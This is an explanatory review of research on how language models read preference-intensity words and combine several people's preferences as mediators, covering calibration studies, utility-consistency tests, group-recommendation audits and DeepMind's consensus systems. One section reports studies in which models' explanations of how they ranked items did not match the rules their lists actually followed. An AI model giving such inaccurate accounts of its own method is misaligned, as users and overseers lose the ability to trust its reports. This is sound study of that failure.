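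Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. Always answering 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but four small models were off by more than 25. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in Tabach's experiment, was off by 15.0 points, a larger error than those of 13 of the other 18 models.

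Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only *k* different values must be off by at least 25/*k* on average. Haiku used 14 values, so its minimum average error was 1.8 points. The rest, which is most of its error, reflects real inconsistency. Larger models might therefore also do better with intensity words. But a model could pass this test and still misread people. If it wrote "strongly" for 60 and read "strongly" as 60, it would be consistent even if everyone who used the word meant 90.

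Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but increased the differences between models. It also introduced some strange errors, such as when GPT-5.4 nano, a very small model, once reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a probability of 90%.

A model's own beliefs can also affect how it interprets a phrase. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described a statement they treated as true, an effect much larger than in people. If intensity words work similarly, a mediator might read "strongly" as stronger when it comes from the side it already agrees with.

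Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined human studies into a table of numerical values for 115 phrases. They then asked models to answer questions in subjects such as maths and medicine, and to express their confidence in words. Using the table to convert those words into numbers helped predict which answers were wrong in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school maths problems, the predictions were worse than chance.

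Duan and colleagues fitted new values for each phrase, choosing those that best predicted whether the model's answers were correct. The fitted values differed substantially from the human ones. A similar method could give "strongly" the value that best predicts what people will give up. That value would be harder to check than a maths answer, because researchers would need to observe what many people actually give up.

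### Ratings with thresholds out of order

Models also turn text into numbers when they rate it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models rate 5,990 social media comments by answering ten questions about each, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. Nine of the questions had five ordered answer choices.

Sachdeva and Boudol analysed the answers with a Rasch model, a statistical tool from psychology that separates the thing being rated from the question and the rater:

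log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here *P*ₖ is the probability of answer *k*, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is the difficulty of the question and α is the strictness of the rater. The threshold τₖ measures how hard it is to move up from answer *k* − 1 to answer *k*. On a scale that works properly, each threshold is higher than the one before.

Suppose the thresholds are out of order on a scale with the answers "slightly", "moderately" and "strongly", so that the threshold is 1 for "moderately" and 0 for "strongly". Let *x* stand for θ − δ − α. "Moderately" is more likely than "slightly" only when *x* is above 1, but "strongly" is more likely than "moderately" whenever *x* is above 0. "Moderately" is therefore never the most likely answer, so it doesn't mark a separate level between the other two.

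The models' thresholds were in order for questions about sentiment, respect, humiliation and attacks, but had no overall order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed closely about violence, scoring 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Several models can therefore give similar ratings without treating the categories as evenly spaced, or even as distinct.

People also have trouble with some of these questions. The survey's designers had reduced the genocide question to two answers because human thresholds were out of order. The models' ratings still ranked the comments much as human ratings did, with a correlation of 0.916, so the problem lies mainly in treating the categories as amounts. Strictness also varied between models. In a larger set of 33, more capable models tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful. A developer who replaced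 a mediator's model with a newer one might therefore change what each rating means without changing the coding.

### Dollar values from a person's description

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied numbers that describe a person's preferences. They gave six models short descriptions written for the experiment. In one, a person wants a cheap flight but would pay "somewhat more" for a much shorter one. The models then answered two kinds of question in dollars. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other asked how much the price of the second of two offers would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

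The self-consistency hypothesis is that a single set of utilities explains a model's average answers to all these questions. Let *U*(*x*) be the value of item *x* in dollars. An offer of *x* at price *p* is then worth *U*(*x*) − *p*. The answer to the first kind of question should be *U*(*x*), and the answer to the second should be

[*U*(*y*) − *q*] − [*U*(*x*) − *p*],

where *y* is the second item and *q* is its price.

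Suppose flight X costs $300 and flight Y costs $400. A model estimates that a person would pay at most $350 for X and $480 for Y. Buying X would leave the person $50 better off and buying Y $80 better off, so Y would have to become $30 more expensive for the person to be indifferent between the two. But when asked directly for this price change, the model estimates that Y would have to become $20 cheaper. The item-difference test compares these two price changes.

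The path test adds a third flight, Z. Suppose the model estimates that Z could cost $10 more before the person was indifferent between X and Z, and that Y could cost $25 more before they were indifferent between Z and Y. Its direct estimate for X and Y should then be $35, the sum of the two amounts.

| Test | Direct answer | Indirect answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item difference | −$20 | (480 − 400) − (350 − 300) = $30 | $50 |
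| Path | −$20 | 10 + 25 = $35 | $55 |

In this example the inconsistency changes the recommendation, because the direct answer favours X but both indirect answers favour Y. The path test also checks the assumption behind the ruler for refunds, which is that adjacent gaps add up.

Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, with 15 repetitions of each question. The questions covered nine combinations of topic and description. All the models failed a joint test of whether, for every combination, some set of utilities fitted the model's answers. Five failed for all nine combinations, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed for four.

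| Model | Path test failed | Item-difference test failed | Item-difference test reversed the preferred offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen had low failure rates, but even the best-fitting utilities missed its average answers about hotels by 44.9% of the typical price, the worst result of the six models. The low failure rates are weak evidence that Qwen is the most consistent model, because its answers probably varied more from one repetition to the next, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect.

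The best-fitting utilities were off by 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, which might be good enough for choosing between very different offers. For hotels, they were off by at least 18.9%. In a smaller experiment, dividing a change into more steps made the path test's errors larger. With GPT-OSS 120B, the average error rose from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with sixteen.

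A model could pass every test without understanding the person. If it ignored the description and valued every flight at $400, it would be consistent, because its direct and indirect answers would both equal the differences in listed price. To test accuracy, researchers would have to ask the people who wrote the descriptions the same questions. Those people might be inconsistent too, since the wording of a question is known to affect how much people say they would pay. Ford and colleagues used no human data, and their descriptions varied what the person emphasised, not whether they cared "slightly" or "strongly".

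One way to handle unreliable weights is to work with a range of them. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) compares this with using average weights in hospital planning, where the weights come from models' importance scores and choices. Planning for the worst case within a range changed the decision in 10 of 16 comparisons about outpatient scheduling and in five of six about emergency departments. The paper cautions that planning this way "does not validate importance scores as objective weights". A range helps only if it contains the weights that the people involved would accept.

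### Whether fixed numbers explain a model's choices

A model might write poor numerical estimates of preference strength but still choose as if it were adding up good ones. Researchers haven't tested this with intensity words, but they have asked whether fixed utilities can explain models' own choices.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, over many pairs, and fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some random variation. The larger the model, the more accurately these utilities predicted its other choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same kind of utilities and found that they almost always rose with the number of people or animals saved (an average rank correlation of 0.9998). But a rank correlation measures only order, so it would be the same whether saving ten people had twice the utility of saving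 one or a hundred times the utility.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested more strictly whether a single utility function describes a model's preferences. They had seven models with publicly downloadable weights compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might hit. If a model has one ranking and makes random errors of the usual kind, and it chooses, for example, A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

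In nearly every case, the models broke this pattern too often for random error to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. The model's answers can then form a cycle, just as the majority preferences of three consistent voters can. When Chawla's team fitted such mixtures, some models needed the equivalent of four or more rankings for a task, but eight of the 28 combinations of model and task needed only one.

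The two sets of results are compatible. A utility function can predict most of a model's choices and still fail an exact test. The models that Chawla and colleagues used were also fairly small. In addition, a model can use several rankings without having several sets of values. Half-lives have one correct order, yet most of the models seemed to use more than one ranking for them, perhaps because they relied on different clues in different answers.

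Forcing a model to choose can also create apparent preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. When asked about preferences directly, models gave one of these answers at least 48.2% of the time. A mediator that must always recommend A or B may therefore recommend one firmly without having weighed anything.

All these experiments study a model's own choices, but a mediator has to represent other people's. Even so, a mediator that uses different rankings in different answers might give two groups opposite recommendations after reading the same messages.

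### Graded quantities inside the network

Early research on how language models represent intensity studied adjectives. *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous* (2020) treats intensity as a direction in the space of numbers that BERT, an early language model, uses to represent words. Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) improved on this method in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*. They subtracted the representation of a mild word, such as "good", from that of an extreme one, such as "awesome", then averaged these differences over many scales and used the resulting direction to rank other adjectives. The best models ordered about 97% of adjective pairs correctly in the easiest of three collections and 70% to 75% in the other two.

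Lin and colleagues also tested whether models infer what listeners infer from a weaker word. Someone who hears that rain is "likely" often infers that it is not certain, because the speaker could have said "certain". GPT-4, then a leading model, did well on ordering the adjectives by strength but no better than a simple statistical baseline on these inferences. A mediator needs both skills, because "I slightly prefer A" may also convey that the person chose not to say "strongly". The models tested are now old, and the tests covered the order of the adjectives but not how much they differ in strength.

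Newer research has found that models represent quantities internally, but the findings are about numerals. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a simple linear formula can recover the logarithm of a number from a model's internal activity. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) also finds that this activity mostly follows a logarithmic scale.

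If models represented intensity words in the same way, equal spacing between the words inside the network would correspond to equal ratios between their strengths. "Slightly", "moderately" and "strongly" might then stand for 2, 4 and 8, and one strong preference would tie with two moderate ones. If equal spacing instead meant equal differences, as in 1, 2 and 3, the two moderate preferences would outweigh the strong one. Researchers who found three evenly spaced points inside a model would therefore still have to find out how the rest of the network uses them.

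Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, came closer to that kind of evidence. They had two open-weight models choose between pairs of tasks and used the choices to estimate a utility for each task. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that predicted the utilities of new tasks, with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When they told a model that it adored or hated cheese, changes along this direction closely matched changes in its choices of tasks involving cheese.

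They also altered the activity directly. In Gemma, pushing one task's activity up along the direction and the other's down could move the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%, while pushing along a random direction had no effect. The same intervention didn't work in Qwen. Showing that a model internally converts intensity words into numbers would require evidence like the Gemma result.

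But the pattern concerned what the model itself would choose. "Adore" and "hate" are also far apart in meaning, so the result doesn't show whether the pattern distinguishes "slightly" from "strongly", or by how much. And a mediator would have to track several people's preferences at once, which a single direction for the model's own preferences might not allow.

### An experiment that varies only the preference word

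No published experiment appears to vary only the intensity word in people's stated preferences and measure how a model's recommendation changes. The studies of internal activity don't include such a test either. The most capable models in the experiments described here, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, now have successors.

A suitable experiment could start with one person who "strongly" prefers A and *n* people who "moderately" prefer B. The researchers would raise *n* until the model recommended B, and then repeat the test with "slightly", with other words and with no intensity word at all. Different rules predict different switching points:

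| Rule | Opponents needed if they "moderately" prefer B | Opponents needed if they "slightly" prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 | 2 |
| Sum, words coded 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum, words coded 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Avoid the largest single loss | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The switching points would also show whether any coding fits. Suppose it takes three moderate preferences to outweigh a strong one, and two slight preferences to outweigh a moderate one. A strong preference is then worth at most six slight ones, so seven slight preferences should outweigh it. If the model still sided with the strong preference, it couldn't be adding up fixed amounts.

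The researchers would have to swap the options, the order of the messages and the people's names, so that the model's biases didn't affect the results. They would also have to use many topics, because Tabach's results suggest that a word's force can change with the situation. In a separate conversation, they could ask the model to put a number on each word. If it wrote 1, 2 and 3 but its switching points fitted 1, 2 and 5, its written numbers would predict its recommendations poorly.

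With an open-weight model, researchers could then look for activity that rises from "slightly" to "strongly" and change it for one participant at a time. If the model uses this activity as a weight, reducing it for the person who strongly prefers A should lower the number of opponents needed to outweigh them. The same change should have no effect on sentences in which "strongly" describes something other than a preference, such as a smell.

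The experiment should use real people, and each should also make choices that reveal what they would give up for their preferred option. Without those choices, the experiment could show how much weight a model gives to "strongly", but not whether the person who wrote it would agree with that weight.

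## How models and AI mediators combine several people's preferences

Most tests of how language models combine people's preferences give the models numbers. The models don't have to interpret words, but the tests still show how they use the amounts they are given. In the largest such audit, Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 2,000 cases in which two users rated the same five options. Half the cases used random ratings from 0 to 10. The other half used real ratings from pairs of people who had rated the same five films on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In 1,200 of the cases, the option with the highest total rating was different from the option that was best for the less satisfied user.

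### Who chooses the rule

Du gave the models each case with three different requests. The first asked only for a joint recommendation. The second told the model not to decide how to trade off the two users' preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The third let the model choose a reasonable approach. The table shows how often the models recommended a single option when the two rules disagreed.

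| Who chooses the rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| The users | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| The model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the users kept the choice for themselves, the models almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked which approach to use. Under the same instruction, they usually made a recommendation if both users had the same favourite (100% of cases for GPT, 98.5% for Claude and 82.8% for Qwen), so they weren't just refusing to answer. When the users had different favourites but both approaches led to the same option, GPT made a recommendation in only 1% of cases and Claude in 65.3%.

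When the models recommended an option, their choices did not all follow the same rule. The next table shows how often they picked the option with the largest sum. Nearly all their other choices matched the option that left the worst-off person best off.

| Ratings | Who chooses the rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Not stated | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
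| Films | Not stated | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Random | The model | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Films | The model | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

When Du told the models which of the two rules to use, they found the right option in all 1,500 trials. But without a stated rule, repeating an identical request changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude. Users who want a particular rule should therefore name it.

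Du's inputs were numerical ratings, and the random ones used a scale that meant the same for both users. The models never had to work out how strong a preference "strongly" expressed, or whether it meant the same from both users. A mediator working from ordinary messages would have to do both before it could apply either rule.

### The same ratings on another scale

In one of Du's cases, option C has the highest total rating, while option D is best for the worst-off person. When left to choose, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. The last row of the table shows the totals after replacing each rating *x* with ln(1 + *x*).

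| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |
| Sum after recoding | 1.61 | 2.71 | 3.00 | **3.22** | 2.20 |

The recoding keeps all the ratings in order, but D now has the highest sum. On the original scale, the second user rated C 5 points above D, and the first user rated it 3 points below D. On the new scale, those differences are 0.69 and 0.92, because the logarithm shrinks differences between high ratings more than differences between low ones. The best worst-off rule still selects D, since the same recoding applies to both users.

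If the ratings record only order, the case for C depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, unless the users have agreed to decide by adding points from 0 to 10. The example also shows why Du was right not to infer a model's reasoning from its choices. A model that picks D might be giving priority to the less satisfied user or adding up ratings on a compressed scale.

### Explanations that don't match the recommendations

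Asking a model how it reached a recommendation may not reveal the method it used. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) tested four small open models on 1,500 fictional groups of four people, who had rated 25, 50 or 75 items from 0 to 100. The models had to list the ten best items for each group and explain their method in simple terms.

The researchers compared each list with the lists that standard rules would produce. Their measure gives 1 for a perfect match and more weight to the top of the list. These are the results for 25 items:

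| Model | Match with largest sum | Match with highest single rating | Match with best worst-off result | Explanations that mention averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 21.4% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 67.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 74.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 97.2% |
| Random list | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | – |

Averaging the ratings and adding them rank the items in the same order here, because every member rated every item. Phi's explanations therefore fit its lists fairly well. Gemma's fit less well, since they usually described averaging the ratings, but its lists were closest to a rule that picks the items with the highest rating from any one person. Llama's explanations were often too vague to check, as 76.2% of them mentioned popular or well-liked items without defining popularity.

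With longer lists of items, the models' explanations described more elaborate methods. Diversity appeared in 11.2% of Mistral's explanations for 25 items and 63.8% for 75. The items had only numbers, with no names or descriptions, so the model could seemingly have made a list diverse only in whose ratings it favoured. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models may have combined several methods, which would also help explain why their lists matched the largest sum less closely when there were more items.

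The evidence is limited because the researchers classified the explanations by keyword and used much smaller models than those in Du's audit. The keyword classifications agreed substantially but not perfectly with the researchers' own reading of 100 examples. Even so, a mediator's statement that it "gave more weight to strong preferences" isn't enough to show that it did.

In a later experiment, *Consensus vs. Dissent*, the same team (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) used a model to choose the rule for each group. They trained small models on 1,152 human judgments of how fair, satisfying and agreeable various group recommendations were. They then used the better model to predict these judgments for the results of six rules, and chose the rule with the best average predicted score. This method selected the largest-sum rule for six of 16 groups.

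The researchers then asked 284 people to judge the recommendations. On a scale from −3 to 3, the model's choices scored highest for fairness (0.82, compared with 0.51 for always using the largest sum) and for likely agreement. Letting members take turns choosing scored slightly higher for satisfaction. Overall, fairness did not differ significantly between methods, but the model's choices did significantly better than the largest sum in groups with two opposing camps.

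This is evidence that no single rule seems fairest for every group. But the judges were outsiders looking at fictional diners' ratings of restaurants. Their approval doesn't show that one diner's rating of 5 meant as much as another's, or that real group members would let a model see their preferences and then choose the rule.

### Adding up predicted agreement

Most AI mediators receive opinions instead of ratings, so they have to predict how much each person would like a proposal. In an early DeepMind study, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), small groups in Britain wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 possible consensus statements, and a separate reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each one. The system then added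 up the predictions using a welfare function and chose the draft with the highest result.

If *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s predicted agreement and there are *n* people, the welfare function is

*W* = [(1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α)).

The number α sets how much the function penalises inequality. At 0, the function is the ordinary average. At 1, where the formula needs a special case, it is the *n*th root of the product. As α grows without limit, only the least satisfied person counts. Applied to the ratings in Du's example, it gives:

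| α | C (ratings 1 and 9) | D (ratings 4 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5** | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | **4** |
| No limit | 1 | **4** |

Setting α to 0.5 ranks the options in the same order as adding the square roots of the ratings. Someone who thinks high ratings exaggerate people's feelings might take square roots to correct for the exaggeration. Someone else might accept the ratings as accurate but want to help the less satisfied user. Both would do the same arithmetic, so a mediator that presents its coding as a neutral measurement may be making a choice about fairness.

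Bakker and colleagues said they assumed for simplicity that preferences were "cardinal and comparable". Participants preferred their system's statements to those of the same model without special training more than 70% of the time. When group members started on different sides of a question, 40.8% of rounds produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The researchers compared the statements by average ratings, but medians, which don't depend on equal steps between ratings, led to the same main conclusions.

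But the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference to how much participants agreed with the statements. Statements chosen for the highest average agreement did no better on average than those chosen for the least satisfied person, and did slightly better for the least satisfied person. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing the highest average already helped dissenters, so the functions tended to favour similar statements.

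The way they trained the reward model suggests another possible reason. Participants had rated statements on a seven-point scale, but the researchers turned the ratings into pairs and trained the model to predict which statement in each pair someone preferred. In the usual version of this method,

*P*(person prefers *s* to *t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*ₛ − *r*ₜ)),

where *r*ₛ and *r*ₜ are the scores for statements *s* and *t*. Adding 10 to all of one person's scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so the training doesn't fix a common zero. A sum doesn't need one, but a rule that looks for the least satisfied person does.

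The gaps between scores are also hard to interpret, because they reflect how predictable a preference is. If 95% of people with a certain opinion slightly prefer *s* to *t*, an accurate model gives *s* a lead of 2.9. If 70% of them strongly prefer *s*, the lead is only 0.8. Bakker and colleagues left out pairs whose ratings differed by one point or less, which removed the slightest preferences and made the model more accurate. But the training treated a two-point difference the same as a six-point one. Adding up such scores may therefore favour people whose preferences are easy to predict over people who care more.

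### Giving numbers to "significantly better"

Some developers of chatbots have put strength of preference back into this kind of training by coding the words directly. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it asked people which of two responses was better, and whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The developers turned these grades into a margin *m* and trained the reward model to minimise

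−log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂ − *m*),

where *r*₁ is the score of the preferred response, *r*₂ is the score of the other, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for *P*. One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the preferred response leads by 3. Without a margin, the penalty is only 0.05, so the model has little reason to change. With a margin of 3, the penalty is 0.69, which pushes the two scores further apart.

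Margins made the reward model slightly more accurate at predicting people's choices, especially when one response was clearly better. Larger margins made it less accurate when the responses were nearly equal. In 2024, Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference project instead multiplied the penalty by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so that mistakes about strong preferences counted more. This worked better than using margins or ignoring the grades.

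Both projects used the obvious coding of 1, 2 and 3, with good reason, because it improved predictions. The improvement shows that the words carry useful information about strength, but other codings that keep the words in order might predict people's choices just as well. The developers could also test their codings on thousands of new choices, whereas a mediator in a single dispute has no comparable test.

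### Turning predictions into rankings

The Habermas Machine, DeepMind's successor to the 2022 system, counts rankings instead of adding up predicted scores. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the machine's counting rule, the Schulze method.

| Step | Bakker and colleagues | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A model writes 16 statements | A model writes many statements, such as 32 |
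| Prediction | A reward model scores each statement for each person | A reward model scores each statement for each person |
| Conversion | None | Each person's scores become a ranking |
| Combination | A welfare function | The Schulze method |
| Participants' response | They rate the chosen statement | They rank the top four statements, criticise the winner and rank revised versions |

The Schulze method compares every pair of statements and counts how many people prefer each. Suppose nine people rank three statements. Four rank them *x*, *y*, *z*, three rank them *y*, *z*, *x*, and two rank them *z*, *x*, *y*. Then six people prefer *x* to *y*, seven prefer *y* to *z*, and five prefer *z* to *x*, so the majorities form a cycle. The method resolves the cycle by comparing chains of majorities, where each chain is as strong as its smallest majority. The direct link from *x* to *y* has a strength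 of 6, while the chain from *y* through *z* to *x* has a strength of 5, so *x* beats *y*. The chain from *x* through *y* to *z* has a strength of 6, while the direct link from *z* to *x* has a strength of 5, so *x* also beats *z* and wins.

According to Revel and Pénigaud, the designers chose this method because it handles nearly identical drafts well. A language model that writes 32 drafts will probably produce several similar ones, and under some voting rules these could raise or lower one another's chances of winning.

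Tessler and colleagues have doubts about comparing preference strength between people, and they worry about overstatement. They also value an explicit voting rule because people can inspect it and change it, for example to give minorities more influence.

The system used rankings and still produced statements that people liked. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. They did so in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. When the designers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval. But that comparison doesn't show whether rankings work better than sums, because removing the election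 also removes the predictions of what each person wants.

### What rankings leave out

Suppose the reward model could predict people's answers on a seven-point scale, where 2 means "disagree", 5 "somewhat agree" and 6 "agree". It makes these predictions for two statements:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Statement Y | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.7 |

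Y wins the vote two to one, although all three people at least somewhat agree with X and one disagrees with Y. A system that looks for common ground should probably pick X. It could do so by choosing the statement that the most people at least somewhat agree with, without adding up scores. This requires people to mean roughly the same thing by "somewhat agree", but it doesn't require the answers to be equally spaced.

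Strength of preference can still legitimately influence the Habermas Machine. Suppose someone strongly wants more buses and slightly opposes a new car park. A good reward model should predict that this person would rank a statement supporting both projects above a statement supporting neither. That ranking reflects the relative strength of the person's own two preferences, and the mediator doesn't have to compare them with anyone else's. Drafts that combine several issues can therefore preserve much of the information about strength that a simple vote on each issue would lose.

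The first model also drafts its statements from people's opinions, so emphatic language may affect which statements enter the election. No voting rule controls this step. Emphatic language could also influence the result through the critiques. Tessler and colleagues report that the initial statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but that the revised statements tended to give minorities more weight. This may be because people who dislike a statement have more to criticise.

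A mediator's uncertainty about people's preferences could also affect the vote count. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a system could consider several possible views for each person, and how likely each is, instead of making a single guess. Suppose it is 99% sure that one person prefers X, and 55% sure that each of two others prefers Y. Y wins two to one if the system counts its best guesses, but X wins if it adds up the probabilities, with 0.99 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.89 expected votes to Y's 1.11.

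This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, and it counts everyone's actual vote equally. But someone who writes "I strongly prefer X" is probably easier to predict than someone who writes "I slightly prefer Y". Emphatic people would then have more influence on the result, even though the system was not designed to measure how much they cared.

### Overstating to a mediator

Both rules in Du's audit can reward exaggeration. In the case with options A to E, the first user prefers D to C, but C has the larger sum. If that user rated D at 7 instead of 4, D's sum would rise to 11, above C's 10. Under the best worst-off rule, D wins, but the second user prefers C. If that user kept C at 9 and rated everything else 0, C's lowest rating would be 1 and every other option's would be 0, so C would win.

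Rankings limit how much people can gain by exaggerating, because putting an option first has the same effect however strongly someone claims to prefer it. Voters may still have an incentive to rank a strong rival to their favorite last, even if it isn't the option they like least. In the Habermas Machine, people would have to do this indirectly, by writing an opinion that leads the reward model to predict a ranking that helps them. For example, a participant with mild doubts about a tax rise might write that no tax rise is ever acceptable, so that the model puts every statement supporting one at the bottom of their list.

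Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes people are sincere. They think the effects of dishonesty are hard to predict because the system is complex, but they say some people might learn to manipulate it after using it repeatedly. They also don't know whether people would take part in good faith if a real political decision depended on the result. They call for research on how to detect insincere opinions and reward honest ones.

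### Letting a model write the utilities

People have less need to compare their feelings when a mediator divides several things among them than when it chooses one outcome for everyone. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) used a language model to assign tasks to people who do paid online studies. The 781 participants each wrote a short description of the tasks they liked and disliked, then ranked 50 tasks.

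The model used the lottery method to turn each description into utilities, answering on the participant's behalf. It gave 1 to the task the participant had ranked first and 0 to the task that seemed to fit the description worst, then set every other task's utility using hypothetical gambles between those two.

The researchers simulated three ways of assigning one task to each person in groups of 50:

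- In a random order, each person takes the highest remaining task on their own ranking.
- Each person applies for one task, and a random draw decides who gets it if several apply.
- In the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, everyone gets the same budget of artificial money and buys chances of getting different tasks. Prices adjust until demand matches supply.

Only the last method used the model's utilities. A small example shows why they can help. Suppose three people all prefer task A to B and B to C:

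| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If each person has an equal chance of each task, person 1's expected utility is 0.63 and the others' is 0.37. In the artificial market, person 1 can buy B for certain, while the other two each buy a half chance of A and otherwise get C. This raises person 1's expected utility to 0.9 and the others' to 0.5.

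Nobody had to decide whether person 1 cared more than person 2, because the mechanism only compares each person's own utility gaps with one another. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten would leave their purchases unchanged. The mechanism balances people's interests by giving them equal budgets, which is an agreed procedure rather than a measurement of how much each person cares. A mediator could use this method to divide up shifts, rooms or tasks, but not to choose a single meeting date.

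In the simulations, the market method did better than the others when many people wanted the same tasks. But the researchers judged the results partly by the same model-written utilities that had produced the assignments, which they acknowledge risks circularity. They therefore invited participants back two days later, and 704 returned. Each saw the tasks the three methods had assigned them and chose a favourite without knowing which method had produced which task.

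When people's tastes differed, about 45% chose the task from the application game and about 35% chose the one from the random order. The market method came last. When tastes were similar, the random order did best, the application game's share fell to about 30%, and the market method's share rose substantially. The paper's abstract overstates this result when it says that participants preferred the model's assignments over simpler alternatives in crowded markets.

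The model's utilities contained information about people's tastes, since the rankings they implied were much closer to participants' own rankings than chance would explain, especially for participants who had spent more effort on ranking. Many participants had sorted only their favourites and left the other tasks near their random starting positions, so disagreements further down the list may not be errors in the model's utilities.

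But the participants' choices can't validate the sizes of the utilities. Picking one task over another shows only which one a person prefers, and they would pick the same one whether the model valued the two at 0.9 and 0.8 or at 0.9 and 0.1. The comparison also changed both the method and the source of the preferences, so either could explain why an assignment was popular. A better test would offer people the actual gambles. If the model gave a task a utility of 0.4, the participant should prefer a 50% chance of their favourite task to that task, but prefer that task to a 30% chance of their favourite. Models often value the same options inconsistently when researchers change the form of the question, so they might fail this test.
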